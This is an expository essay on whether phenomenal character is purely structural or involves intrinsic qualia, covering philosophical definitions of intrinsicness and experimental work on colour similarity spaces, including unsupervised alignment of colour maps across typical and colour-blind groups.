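# Structuralism about phenomenal character and the case for intrinsic qualia

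## The two views and what they disagree about

Phenomenal character is what it is like for someone to have an experience, such as seeing a ripe orange or smelling mint. Philosophers disagree about what gives an experience its character. Structuralists hold that its similarities to and differences from other experiences fully determine its character. Their opponents hold that each experience also has a feel of its own, which these relations don't fully capture. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of mind, but it also matters to psychologists and neuroscientists, since the relations among experiences are the part they know how to measure.

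Colour is the usual example. Colour experiences have *qualities*, meaning respects in which experiences feel alike or different, such as the redness in seeing red. Seeing orange resembles seeing red more than it resembles seeing green, and orange lies between red and yellow. Qualities in other senses can also be ordered by similarity. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, point out that parmesan smells more like vomit than like mint. A *quality space* arranges all the qualities of one sense so that more similar qualities are closer together.

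Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, describes the standard space for colour. Hue runs around a circle, saturation (how vivid the colour is) grows with distance from the central axis, and brightness rises along that axis towards white. Purple resembles both red and blue, so it joins the two ends of the visible spectrum. Wavelengths of visible light lie on a straight line from about 400 to 700 nanometres, but the hues people experience form a ring, so their order does not come from the physics of light alone.

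The geometry can also include numerical detail that is not part of experience. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, observe that nobody experiences two qualities as being a particular number of degrees of similarity apart. Experience does include comparisons of similarity.

Both sides accept that experiences stand in these relations. The structuralist adds that there is nothing further to phenomenal character. Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, calls phenomenal experience "a relational, not an intrinsic affair". The philosopher Austen Clark, whom Fink and colleagues quote, thinks the best definition of orange anyone can give is that it is a reddish yellow, as close to red as to yellow, complementary to turquoise, and so on. On his view, a set of relational facts makes an experience one of orange, even though the person does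 not experience them as relational. He calls it an illusion that an orange patch has one simple quality, complete in itself.

This claim has some intuitive support, since it is hard to say much about orange without comparing it to something. Fink and colleagues also cite David Papineau's point that people typically cannot tell two neighbouring shades of blue apart when they see them one after the other, but may well do so when the shades are side by side. If people clearly grasped each shade's own quality, one might expect them to do better when they see the shades in turn. This evidence is only suggestive, because a poor memory for shades would produce the same result.

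Defenders of *intrinsic qualia*, qualities whose nature includes more than their relations to other qualities, reverse the order of explanation. They say that seeing red resembles seeing orange because of what each is like, and that without those feels there would be no resemblance. C. I. Lewis introduced the idea of qualia in this sense. Joseph Levine, a later defender, accepts that relations can help people identify an experience, and someone on his side may grant that each experience has a unique place in the quality space. But Levine denies that its place makes the experience what it is. Similarly, a street address can pick out one house without being what the house consists of. Current defenders include many Russellian monists, who hold that intrinsic properties underlying physical structure also constitute consciousness.

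The two views disagree about a person who has only ever experienced one colour. On the classical qualia view, as Fink and colleagues describe it, this person would still know which colour it was. On their own structuralist view, the person could not know this, or even that it was a colour. The views also disagree about colour blindness. If each colour gets its character from its place among all the others, people with red–green colour blindness not only fail to tell some colours apart but also experience every colour differently from other people. A defender of intrinsic qualia can allow that people with red–green colour blindness experience blue the same way as anyone else.

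One current position combines parts of both views. Relations hold between kinds of experience, such as red and orange, but also within a single experience, such as seeing a hand resting on a book. Integrated information theory builds on the relations within an experience. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026), its proponents hold that an experience is a structure derived from its physical substrate, and that it feels the way it does in an absolute sense, not relative to anything else. They agree with structuralists that phenomenal character is structure, and with the opposition that an experience does not get its character from other experiences.

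### Three claims under one name

In *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, Lee and Fink define structuralism at its broadest as an approach whose central aim is to investigate the structures of conscious experience. Almost anyone can share that research interest, but the name also refers to three more specific claims.

*Metaphysical structuralism* is the claim that phenomenal character consists entirely of relations among qualities. If it is true, there are no intrinsic qualia. In this dispute, "structuralism" without a qualifier most naturally means this view, which some writers call "ontic" or "ontological" structuralism. Lyre defends it, and Negro (2025) opposes it in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*.

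*Epistemic structuralism* is the claim that people can know only the structure of experience, even if experience has other features. It is modeled on a view in the philosophy of physics that theories reveal the structure of matter but not its inner nature. David Chalmers doubts that this idea carries over to consciousness. In a note added in 2022 to *Phenomenal Structuralism* (2012), he argues that it is easier to believe that matter has unknowable features beyond its structure than that consciousness does. The feature that poses a problem for structuralists is something like the redness of seeing red, which seems to be just the sort of thing people do know. Anyone who accepts intrinsic redness but claims it is unknowable needs to explain why.

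*Methodological structuralism* is the claim that science should study the structure of experience, whether or not experience has other features. Lee and Fink instead use "methodological" for the view that scientific methods yield knowledge only of structure, which is a form of the epistemic claim. Chalmers has some sympathy with a weaker version of the methodological claim. He wants structure at the core of the science but leaves researchers free to ask, for instance, which brain states go with phenomenal redness. Kob defends the method while leaving open what determines phenomenal character. Fink and colleagues lean towards the metaphysical claim, but their paper argues only for a method.

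Methodological structuralism is a claim about what to study, so someone who believes in intrinsic qualia can accept it. In *Three Comments in Case of a Structural Turn in Consciousness Science*, Kleiner distinguishes *structural* from *structuralist* work. Structural work uses mathematics to describe experience, and even a set of qualities with no relations among them counts as a mathematical structure. Structuralist work also claims that each item in the description has a place that no other item could occupy. Most of the spaces that scientists use do not meet this condition. On an infinite flat plane, for example, every point has the same distance relations as every other, so distances alone cannot single out any point.

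So even an accurate map of colour similarity does not by itself favour either side. Kleiner goes further and treats structuralism as equivalent to the condition that every item has a unique place. That gives a clear formal test, but Levine's point suggests that passing it would not be enough to establish structuralism, because a quality could have a unique place and still have a nature that does not come from that place.

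### From Russell to quality spaces

Bertrand Russell was an early defender of the idea that we can know only structure, arguing in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that our perceptions let us validly infer only the structure of the external world. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that knowing only structure means knowing little more than how many things there are.

In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), known as the *Aufbau*, Rudolf Carnap tried to characterise experiences wholly by their structure, using a single relation, the similarity among them. Roughly, he took whole momentary experiences, collected them into the largest groups whose members all resemble one another, and used these groups to represent qualities. The group of all experiences containing a certain red, for example, would represent that red.

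Nelson Goodman described two cases in which this method fails. If blue never appears in anyone's experience without red, the experiences containing blue form only a part of the group containing red, and a method that selects the largest groups never identifies blue. Or suppose that one experience contains red and blue, another blue and green, and a third green and red. Each pair shares a colour, so the method puts all three in one group, although no colour is common to all three. As Chalmers reads him, Goodman's underlying complaint is that a single similarity relation is not enough to recover the full character of experience.

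A structuralist can replace one relation with several, each with degrees, because two colours can be alike in how red or green they are but differ in how yellow or blue they are. Chalmers thinks this helps only up to a point. If we know only that there are two experiences and that they differ in every respect, their character is still largely undetermined. Relations narrow down the character of experiences more when they connect a large number of them.

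Later writers drew on the psychology of perception, which had such numbers. Kleiner regards Clark's *Sensory Qualities* (1993) and David Rosenthal's papers on quality spaces, which began around the same time, as the pioneering works. Clark later argued that the basic relation in the senses is difference, not similarity, since what a sensory system does is discriminate. Rosenthal's method also starts from discrimination. An experimenter gradually changes a stimulus until the subject notices a difference. Rosenthal intends the theory to cover every sense, and researchers have since constructed quality spaces for pitch, taste and smell.

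### Chalmers's model of a visual state

Chalmers's own repair of Carnap drops similarity as the starting point and uses coordinates. For simplicity he pretends that experience is entirely visual, and that a visual experience consists only of colours across a flat field. Let A be the set of real numbers from −1 to 1. A place in the field is a pair (x, y), where x runs from left to right and y from bottom to top, so the places make up the set A². A colour is a triple (a, b, c), with one coordinate on a red–green axis, one on a yellow–blue axis and one for brightness, so the colours make up A³. A person's total experience at a moment is then a function

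f: A² → A³

which assigns a colour to every place in the field.

Suppose a = 1 is the reddest value and a = −1 the greenest, and b = 1 is the bluest and b = −1 the yellowest. Someone whose whole view is a plain orange wall is in a state where f(x, y) = (0.5, −0.5, 0.4) for every x and y. If a blue plate hangs in the middle of the wall, f is (0, 1, 0.4) near (0, 0) and unchanged elsewhere. The coordinates also put orange in the right position, since at a given brightness its triple is halfway between those for red, (1, 0, 0.4), and yellow, (0, −1, 0.4).

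Real vision is far more complicated, as Chalmers says, and it is hard to see what coordinates would capture the experience of thinking or of recognising a friend. A structuralist could answer that such experiences contain nothing beyond low-level features like colour, shape and location, but that is itself a substantial claim.

A more basic difficulty is that a function from pairs to triples need not describe an experience. The same function could record temperature, humidity and air pressure across a map. We have to say what the coordinates stand for, and Chalmers distinguishes three strengths of description by how much we say about this.

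The *weak* description specifies only that the coordinates measure phenomenal dimensions, that is, ways in which experiences vary. The term "phenomenal dimension" needs some restriction, because if any assignment of numbers to experiences counted as one, almost any collection of experiences would fit the model. This is a version of Newman's objection. Chalmers suggests limiting the term to natural or fundamental aspects of experience. Even then, the weak description seems to leave open whether the experience involves colour. Perhaps some creature experiences sounds spread across a two-dimensional field in the pattern that f describes. A determined structuralist will say that no such creature is possible, because the difference between sights and sounds is itself structural.

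The *intermediate* description adds that three of the dimensions are dimensions of colour and two are dimensions of space. That rules out the sounds, but it relies on the notion of colour, which is not obviously structural. It also doesn't specify the order of the colour axes. The triple (1, 0, 1) stands for a pure red if the order is red, blue, brightness, and for a pure blue if the order is blue, red, brightness, so the description leaves open which of the two the person sees. This resembles the old puzzle of the inverted spectrum, in which one person's red is like another's green. The structuralist can fairly reply that other relations may distinguish the axes, since the real space of colours is lopsided and yellows can be lighter than blues. The example shows that three coordinates are not enough to determine the colour, but it is harder to tell whether the whole body of relations is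 also insufficient.

The *strong* description names the axes as redness, blueness, brightness, left–right and up–down. With the axes named, the description plausibly leaves out nothing about the experience. But the word "redness" adds information that the numbers did not contain. To understand the word in the required sense, a reader must already know what red is like, and that does not seem to be knowledge of a relation. Chalmers therefore doubts that the strong description counts as structuralism, and he suspects that "left" and "up" may raise the same problem.

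Chalmers supports this point with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. He argues that she could learn every mathematical and structural fact about the state of someone looking at roses and still not be in a position to know what seeing them is like. The weak and intermediate descriptions would not help her, and the strong one would help only if she already had the concepts of redness and blueness. Any description Mary can understand therefore leaves something out, and one she cannot understand is not really structural. Chalmers concludes that structuralism about phenomenal character is false.

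How much this proves depends on what one assumes about Mary. Chalmers thinks the structuralist's most consistent reply is to keep the weak description and deny that it leaves any truth about the experience unsettled. He thinks Carnap would have dismissed Mary's supposed discovery as meaningless. Kleiner suggests that if structure is enough to single out each experience, Mary might overcome her ignorance without ever seeing red, by using her neuroscience to reproduce the structure of red experiences within her own range of experience. Metaphysical structuralism is also a claim about what the relations determine, which is different from what Mary can work out inside her room. Her ignorance counts against it only if we add the premise that relations that fixed the character of seeing red would also put her in a position to know it.

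Suppose someone had a complete list of the similarities and differences among all the experiences a person could have, in every respect and to every degree. Structuralists think this list would settle everything about what it is like for that person to see orange, while defenders of intrinsic qualia think it would leave the most important part open.

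## What it means for a quality to be intrinsic or relational

Defenders of intrinsic qualia think that what seeing orange is like *in itself* would be left open. Philosophers have a general theory of what things are like in themselves, worked out mostly for physical properties such as shape and mass. It gives "intrinsic" a fairly exact meaning, but not quite the one that the dispute about experience needs.

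### Defining "intrinsic"

Roughly, a thing has its intrinsic properties because of how it is, and its extrinsic properties at least partly because of how it relates to other things. Being an uncle, for example, is extrinsic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002), Dan Marshall and Brian Weatherson give the example of a person's mass, which is intrinsic, and their weight, which is extrinsic because it depends on the gravity around them.

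As a definition, though, this is circular. Marshall points out in *Analyses of Intrinsicality in terms of Naturalness* that "how a thing is" has to mean how it is *intrinsically*. If it meant how the thing is in every respect, being an uncle would count as intrinsic, because having a niece or nephew is part of how an uncle is.

In 1982 Jaegwon Kim suggested, in effect, that a property is intrinsic if a lonely thing could have it. A thing is *lonely* if nothing else exists apart from its own parts, and *accompanied* if something does. Only things that might not have existed count as company, because otherwise numbers, if they exist necessarily, would accompany everything. A lonely thing could be a cube but could not be an uncle. Lewis noticed that this test wrongly counts loneliness itself as intrinsic, since a lonely thing has the property of being lonely.

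Rae Langton and David Lewis (1998), in *Defining 'intrinsic'*, repaired Kim's proposal in steps, beginning with a stronger requirement. A property is *independent of accompaniment* if a lonely thing can have it, a lonely thing can lack it, an accompanied thing can have it, and an accompanied thing can lack it. Being a cube meets all four conditions, but being lonely does not, because no accompanied thing can be lonely.

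Some extrinsic properties are also independent of accompaniment. One example is the property of being either a lonely cube or an accompanied non-cube. A lonely cube has it and a lonely sphere lacks it, while an accompanied sphere has it and an accompanied cube lacks it. Yet the property is extrinsic, since a lonely cube would lose it if a second object appeared. Langton and Lewis therefore exclude *disjunctive* properties, those that we can express as an "either–or" combination of properties much more *natural* than the combination itself. Natural properties are, roughly, those that make things really similar, such as mass and charge. A property is *basic intrinsic* if it is independent of accompaniment and is neither disjunctive nor the negation of a disjunctive property.

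The last step counts some harmless combinations of properties as intrinsic after all. Two things, actual or possible, are *duplicates* if they have exactly the same basic intrinsic properties, and a property is intrinsic if duplicates never differ in whether they have it. Being either cubical or made of tin is disjunctive, so it is not basic, but it is intrinsic because duplicates never differ in this respect.

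Marshall and Josh Parsons found that the property of being such that there is a cube causes trouble for this definition. If a cube exists anywhere, everything has this property. It is independent of accompaniment, because a lonely cube has it, a lonely sphere lacks it, a sphere near a cube has it, and a sphere whose only company is a pyramid lacks it. It is also extrinsic, since a sphere near a cube has it only because of the cube. Langton and Lewis (2001), in *Marshall and Parsons on ‘Intrinsic’*, replied that the property is disjunctive, because we can express it as "being a cube, or a non-cube accompanied by a cube" and it is much less natural than either half. Marshall doubts this because Lewis's own remarks suggest that properties with shorter definitions in basic terms are more natural, and "there is a cube" is shorter than "there is a cube other than this thing".

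The main rival definition does not use naturalness. In *Intrinsicality without Naturalness*, Witmer, Butchard and Trogdon (2005) object that they don't know how to assess claims about which properties are natural. They imagine that physicists find the simplest laws of nature by treating "being a lonely solid or an accompanied liquid" as a fundamental category. If naturalness depends on a property's role in physics, this property would be natural and therefore intrinsic, which they consider absurd. Their definition relies instead on the relation of having one property *in virtue of* another. A thing has a property in an intrinsic fashion if that property, and every property in virtue of which the thing has it, is independent of accompaniment. A property is intrinsic if anything that could have it would have it in that fashion. Being such that there is a cube is therefore not intrinsic, because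 a sphere has that property in virtue of being accompanied by a cube, and no lonely thing can be accompanied by anything.

Marshall thinks definitions of this kind have their own problem, because a fact about one thing can hold in virtue of a fact about something separate. On common views about sets, the set whose only member is Barack Obama exists because Obama does, although he is not a part of the set. Yet existing seems to be intrinsic. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition, but they can still use the clear cases.

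### Three questions about redness

Arguments about whether redness is intrinsic often mix three questions. One is about *solitude*: could an experience be an experience of red if there were no other experiences? Another is about *identity*: do a quality's relations to other qualities settle which quality it is? The remaining one is about the *order of explanation*: does seeing red resemble seeing orange because of what each is like, or is each like what it is because of the resemblances? (Gilbert Harman's attack on the "intrinsic quality" of experience concerns a further matter, whether people are ever aware of features of their experience as opposed to features of the things they perceive.)

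Structuralism is a view about identity and the order of explanation. A structuralist can accept a universe that contains only one experience, an experience of red, because the relations structuralism is about hold among qualities, not among particular episodes of seeing. Redness can lie between orange and purple even if nobody ever sees orange.

A structuralist has to say which other qualities help make red what it is. If only the qualities that a subject actually experiences count, no one could experience red as their only colour. If the qualities that the subject *could* experience count, this is possible for a subject who is able to see other colours. Someone who saw red once and died before seeing any other colour could have a full experience of red, but a creature whose visual system could only ever produce one colour could not. A structuralist might instead count every quality that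 any creature could experience. Then even the one-colour creature might see red, but something other than its own range of possible experiences would have to make its colour red rather than blue. The structuralist would also have to give up the claim that people with red–green colour blindness experience every colour differently from other people.

Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), who are proponents of integrated information theory, lend support to the middle option, on which possible experiences count. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, they hold that each experience feels as it does absolutely, not relative to others, but also that a specific experience necessarily differs from other possible ones. On their account, a system must have a repertoire of other possible states, whether or not it ever enters them.

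A solitary experience is also different from an isolated quality. *Approaching the nature of consciousness through a phenomenal analysis of early vision* argues against treating simple qualia as separable from the whole field of experience. Someone who sees red sees it somewhere, spread over some area. So imagining a solitary experience of red does not involve imagining redness with nothing else, and even if such an experience is possible, it does not follow that redness could occur in isolation.

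If solitary red is possible, redness may well be intrinsic by Langton and Lewis's definition, even if structuralism is true. If we set aside the brain and count only other experiences as company, experiences with redness and experiences without it could each occur alone or accompanied. Redness is then independent of accompaniment, so it is intrinsic unless it is disjunctive. This odd result arises because the definition concerns whether having a property depends on what other *things* exist, while structuralists say that redness depends on other *qualities*.

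Marshall and Weatherson describe a notion, that of a *local* property, that fits the dispute better than Langton and Lewis's definition of intrinsicness. They point out that the definition makes "being such that there is a number" intrinsic, if numbers exist necessarily, because duplicates can never differ in it. A property is local if, in saying that a thing has it, we describe only that thing, its parts and how the parts are related to one another. On a structuralist view, redness is not local, because to call an experience red is partly to talk about orange, purple and the other colors. When defenders of intrinsic qualia call redness intrinsic, they mean at least that it is local.

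Identity and the order of explanation are easy to confuse. Someone on Levine's side can accept that redness has a unique pattern of resemblances, and could not exist without it, and still say that redness explains the resemblances rather than the other way round. In the same way, Ann's and Ben's heights explain why she is taller than him, even though, given those heights, she had to be taller.

The word "individuate" blurs this difference. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* starts from the claim that relations can individuate phenomenal character, and concludes that intrinsic, non-relational qualia have no place in the account. If individuating a quality means picking it out reliably, the conclusion doesn't follow. Kob is more careful, and assumes only that relations are enough to tell the elements apart, "regardless of their nature".

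### The parallel with mass

A similar dispute about mass shows why the order of explanation matters. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined by a metal cylinder kept near Paris, so a bag of flour had a mass of two kilograms if it was twice as massive as the cylinder. *Absolutists* about mass say that the bag and the cylinder each have a mass of their own, and that these masses explain the two-to-one ratio. *Comparativists* say that the ratios are basic and that there is no further fact about how massive each body is.

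The two sides part ways over what would happen if every mass in the universe doubled. All the ratios would stay the same, so comparativists say that nothing about mass would have changed. Absolutists reply that the change would show up in how things move. The speed a body needs to escape from a planet is

v = √(2GM/r)

where G measures the strength of gravity, M is the planet's mass and r is the distance from its centre. At the surface of the Earth, ignoring the air, this is about 11.2 kilometres per second. If the Earth had twice the mass and the same size, it would be about 15.8. A probe leaving at 13 kilometres per second would escape from the actual Earth but fall back to the doubled one, although its mass has the same ratio to the Earth's in both cases.

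This example appears to favor the absolutist, but it doesn't settle who is right. M appears in the formula only multiplied by G, so doubling G has exactly the same effect on the probe as doubling M. A comparativist can therefore describe the second case as one in which the masses stand in the same ratios and gravity is stronger. The drawback is that the comparativist must then put into the laws of nature a difference that the absolutist puts into the bodies.

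Ratios of mass correspond to similarities among qualities, and absolute masses to intrinsic qualia. Doubling every mass corresponds to changing every quality while leaving all the similarities as they were. But absolutists about mass can at least point to a probe that falls back instead of escaping. It is hard to see what a defender of intrinsic qualia could point to, apart from what the experiences would be like, because people would judge similarities just as before.

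If mass is only a matter of ratios between bodies, a body alone in the universe has no particular mass, since its only ratio is to itself, and that is always one. But someone could say instead that the ratios hold between the magnitudes themselves, so that two kilograms is twice one kilogram even if nothing has either mass. Then a lone body could have a mass of two kilograms, and that magnitude would get its identity from its place among the others. A structuralist can think of red that occurs alone in the same way.

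The problem for this view of mass is that every magnitude has the same kind of place on the scale. For any mass, there is another twice as great and another half as great, so masses cannot be distinguished by their ratios alone. A structuralist about colour needs the space of colours to be less uniform than the scale of masses.

### Structure inside one experience

A property can be both relational and intrinsic. Marshall and Weatherson give the example of having longer legs than arms. This property consists in a relation between parts of one person, so the person can have it whatever the rest of the world is like. They note the possible objection that being an arm or a leg may itself be extrinsic, but having a part at all is surely both relational and intrinsic. A thing can have an *intrinsic structure* in this sense, such as the arrangement of rooms in a house.

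A single experience can contain relations. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* gives a simple example, in which someone looks at a reference colour chip and two others, and one of the two looks less similar to the reference than the other does. This comparison is part of what the experience is like. By contrast, the resemblance between today's experience of red and yesterday's experience of orange holds between two experiences and need not be part of either. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* uses the term *intra-phenomenal* for structures inside a single experience, such as the way smaller regions of the visual field lie within larger ones.

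Hendren and colleagues say that "intrinsic structure" can sound like a contradiction to people who start from physics. If we picture dividing matter until we reach basic entities such as electrons, nothing seems to have a structure in itself. Hendren and colleagues start instead from experience, where introspection reveals something that exists for itself and has parts standing in relations. The example of arms and legs gives a more modest answer that doesn't depend on introspection. If the related items are parts of one thing, the structure belongs to that thing.

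It is less clear that structure inside an experience can account for redness. Comparing the three chips seems to require that each already looks some way. A person whose whole visual field was one even red would see no colour contrast but would presumably still see red. Hendren and colleagues concede that redness "just feels monolithically red". They conjecture that it has an inner structure that introspection can't reveal, and they call their present notion of that structure a placeholder. If they are right, red resembles orange because the two have similar inner structures, so the similarities depend on the qualities.

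### Do relations need something to relate?

According to a well-known argument, structure cannot be everything, because a relation needs things that stand in it, called *relata*. The argument is that these relata must have intrinsic natures, meaning natures they have apart from the relation. For experience, this would mean that red, orange and yellow could not resemble one another to various degrees unless each had a nature of its own.

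Nearly everyone accepts that relations need relata, the things they relate. It is more doubtful that relata must have intrinsic natures. This is convincing for heights, since Ann could not be taller than Ben if neither had any height. It is less convincing for points in space. A point has a distance and a direction from every other point, and it is hard to say what else there is to it. If qualities are like points, as the phrase "quality space" suggests, then the fact that they stand in relations does not show that they have intrinsic natures.

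Even if the step is sound, it may not lead to qualia. Experiences could be brain events with intrinsic physical properties such as mass and charge. They would then have an intrinsic nature, but not one that anyone feels. To reach qualia, the defender needs a premise about similarity in particular. Witmer and colleagues supply one, although they are not writing about experience. They maintain that resemblance is always resemblance in some respect, and that in ordinary talk the respects are intrinsic properties. If so, experiences of red and orange must be alike in some intrinsic respect, and since they are alike in how they feel, that respect should also be a matter of how they feel.

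This argument is better than the general one because it relies on a special feature of resemblance. A structuralist can avoid it by starting from discrimination, as Austen Clark and David Rosenthal do, and saying that two qualities are close when a subject finds it hard to tell them apart. Difficulty in telling things apart doesn't require a shared respect. The defender of intrinsic qualia will say that red is harder to tell from orange than from green because of how the colors look. The structuralist can instead explain this by the workings of the visual system. Introspection alone can't establish either explanation, since noticing that red and orange look alike doesn't reveal whether the likeness explains the difficulty or the reverse.

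A structuralist can also reply directly that the relata have only relational natures, so there is nothing more to orange than the relations Clark lists. Critics object that this is circular. If orange depends on red for its nature, and red depends on orange, neither seems to get a nature at all.

This fails as an objection to *defining* qualities by their relations. In a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 centimetres, only one corner is 3 centimetres from one of the other corners and 4 centimetres from the other. The remaining two can be identified in the same way, so the distances are enough to identify all three corners without taking any of them as given. The method doesn't work for a triangle with equal sides, because all its corners fit the same description. Whether real quality spaces are asymmetrical enough for the method to work is partly a question for experiments.

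The charge of circularity is harder to answer when it is about what explains what. Two corners can be 3 centimetres apart only if there are two of them, so the distances seem to presuppose the corners they are supposed to account for. In the same way, red and orange can be similar to a certain degree only if they are already two qualities. The usual reply is that each quality depends on the structure as a whole, not on any other quality, and that neither the structure nor its members come first. This avoids the circle, but the structuralist can no longer say that similarities explain qualities. The remaining claim is that redness has no nature outside the structure, and defenders of intrinsic qualia disagree with that just as much.

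## Experiments on similarity: how quality spaces are measured and compared

Hendren and colleagues point out that people find it easier to compare two experiences than to describe one, and experiments on the shape of colour space rely on this. Someone who can't describe how orange looks can still say that it looks more like red than like blue.

### From ratings to a map

Experimenters collect these comparisons in two main ways. One is to look for *just noticeable differences*, the smallest changes a person can detect. If someone gets from red to orange in 20 such steps and from red to yellow in 35, orange counts as closer to red than yellow does. The other is to show people pairs of colours and ask how different they look. Counting steps can give more detail, while ratings also cover colours that are far apart.

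Suppose someone rates four colours on a scale from 0 (most similar) to 7 (most different). The experimenter enters the ratings in a *dissimilarity matrix*, which has one row and one column for each colour. The numbers here are invented:

| | Red | Orange | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Orange | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Blue | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

*Multidimensional scaling* turns this table into a map. A computer program places a point for each colour and moves the points until the distances between them are as close as possible to the ratings. These four colours don't fit on a straight line. Yellow and blue are each 5 from red, so on a line they would have to be either 10 apart or in the same place, but their rating is 7.

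The four colors fit on a flat surface. If red is at (0, 0) and yellow at (5, 0), orange can go at about (2.5, 1.7), which is 3 from both. Blue has to be 5 from red and 7 from yellow, so it goes at about (0.1, 5.0) or (0.1, −5.0). The first position is about 4.1 from orange and the second about 7.1. Blue belongs at the second, which is very close to the rating of 7. Only the distances matter, so rotating or flipping the map changes nothing.

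Researchers work out the number of dimensions from the ratings, and it can depend on what they show people. According to *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, the evidence is unclear even for brightness. Madigan and Brainard found that one dimension was enough to explain ratings of brightness, but Logvinenko and Maloney needed two when the lighting varied.

### Matching two maps without colour names

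The simplest way to compare two people's maps, and one neuroscientists often use, is to pair up the colours by name and check whether the ratings agree. This method assumes that the same colour chip produces corresponding experiences in both people, which is what the comparison was meant to test.

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) compare two groups' maps of colour similarity without assuming that one group's red matches the other's. Their method, *unsupervised alignment*, removes the colour names and looks for the matching between the maps that best preserves the distances within each. One group's red could match the other's green, or something between orange and pink.

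The technique they use is Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. Imagine equal piles of sand on all the colours of the first map, which a program has to move onto the colours of the second. There is no distance between the two maps, so how far the sand travels can't matter. What makes a plan costly is distortion. The cost goes up when sand from two similar colours ends up on two very different ones, or the other way round. The program looks for the plan G that minimises

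Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Gᵢₖ Gⱼₗ

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity between colours i and j on the first map, D′ₖₗ is the dissimilarity between colours k and l on the second, and Gᵢₖ is the share of all the sand that goes from i to k.

Suppose a second person rates the same four colours, labelled only w, x, y and z. The ratings are 4 for w and x, 3 for x and y, 5 for w and y, 5 for w and z, 7 for x and z, and 7 for y and z. If we match red with w, orange with x, yellow with y and blue with z, only one of the six pairs disagrees with the first person's ratings, and only by 1. Each colour has a weight of ¼ and each pair appears twice in the sum, so the mismatch score is 2 × 1² × ¼ × ¼ = 0.125. If we match red with y and yellow with w instead, three pairs disagree, by 1, 2 and 2, and the score is 1.125. The first matching has the lowest score of all 24 one-to-one matchings.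 If w turns out to be the second person's red, the program has found the right match from the ratings alone.

With many colours, there are too many possible matchings to try them all, so the program has to search, and it can get stuck on a mediocre one. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran 200 searches for each comparison and kept the best-fitting result. They used the names of the colours only afterwards, to check how many matches were right.

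### Typical and atypical colour vision

The participants did the experiment online, on their own computers. In each trial they saw two coloured discs on a grey background for a quarter of a second and then rated how different the discs looked. The team used 93 colours, which make 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself. After dropping inattentive participants, they had ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision.

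They also recruited 548 people who said they were colour blind, and kept 257. Most of the screening used Ishihara plates, which show a number made of coloured dots. The researchers excluded people who read too many of the plates that require typical colour vision. They also excluded people who failed plates that someone with red–green colour blindness can read, since these people might have been faking. Most of those who remained probably had some form of red–green colour blindness.

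No participant rated more than 162 different pairs, which is too few to build a personal map. The team therefore pooled 75 ratings from each of 128 people to make each group's map. They compared two groups with typical vision, two with atypical vision, and one of each, and repeated each comparison with 20 random selections of people. The table gives the average percentage of colours whose correct partner was the program's best match, or among its best three or five.

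| Comparison | Best match | Best three | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

An accuracy of 51% is good for a task with 93 colours, where a match with a neighbouring shade counts as an error. The correct colour was nearly always among the five best candidates, so the similarities among colours were sufficient to identify most of them at least roughly, without using names. This supports the structuralist's assumption that colour space is irregular enough that its members are not interchangeable.

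The failure to match the typical and atypical groups is harder to interpret. In one comparison, the two groups' dissimilarities still had a correlation of 0.66, against 0.88 for two typical groups. The team's simulations show that with a correlation of about 0.7, alignment can be anything from almost perfect to no better than chance. Kawakita and colleagues think the likely cause is a local difference in structure, with reds and greens lying close together on the atypical group's map. The tasks also differed slightly, since people with typical vision used a scale from 0 to 7 and the others used one from −4 to 4 without a zero.

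This result is compatible with both groups experiencing blue in the same way, because the program matches all the colours at once, so a difference among the reds and greens can spoil the matches for blues as well. The result therefore does not establish the structuralist claim that people with red–green colour blindness experience every colour differently.

The results also concern groups, and two large groups can have almost the same average map even if their members differ a good deal. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers asked people to compare three colours at a time, from a set of 58, and built a separate three-dimensional space for each participant. These personal spaces were better at predicting a participant's remaining judgements, which suggests that averages hide real differences. Kawakita and colleagues estimate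 that reliably comparing two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each.

### Children and adults

A three-year-old could not be expected to give 4,000 ratings, so Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task*, used a simpler task. Children and adults judged the similarity of pairs of colours on a four-level scale, without having to describe the colours. The researchers made maps from these judgements and concluded that the structure of children's colour experience is similar to that of adults. They also reported small changes with age in colour categories and in the distinction between warm and cool colours.

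Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, argue that the changes in these judgments with age may be only noise. They simulated each child by making a randomly chosen adult's answers less reliable. They replaced 20 per cent of the answers with random ones for a three-year-old and 5 per cent for a twelve-year-old, and added further variation that was also greater for younger children. The simulated children showed the same changes with age as the real ones.

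This happens because the scale has a lowest and a highest rating. Suppose similarity is rated from 1 to 4, and adults always give red and blue a 1. A child who agrees with them, but answers at random a fifth of the time, will sometimes give a 2, 3 or 4 and can never give less than 1. The child's average is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3. Red and blue therefore seem slightly more alike for the child than for adults, although the child sees them just as adults do.

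This objection casts doubt on the reported differences between children and adults but not on their overall similarity, which may be greater than reported if the objection is right. In a published reply, Moriguchi's team maintained that children's colour structure is similar to adults'. However, the youngest children's ratings were unreliable, so they are weak evidence of how closely the two structures agree.

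### Is dissimilarity a kind of distance?

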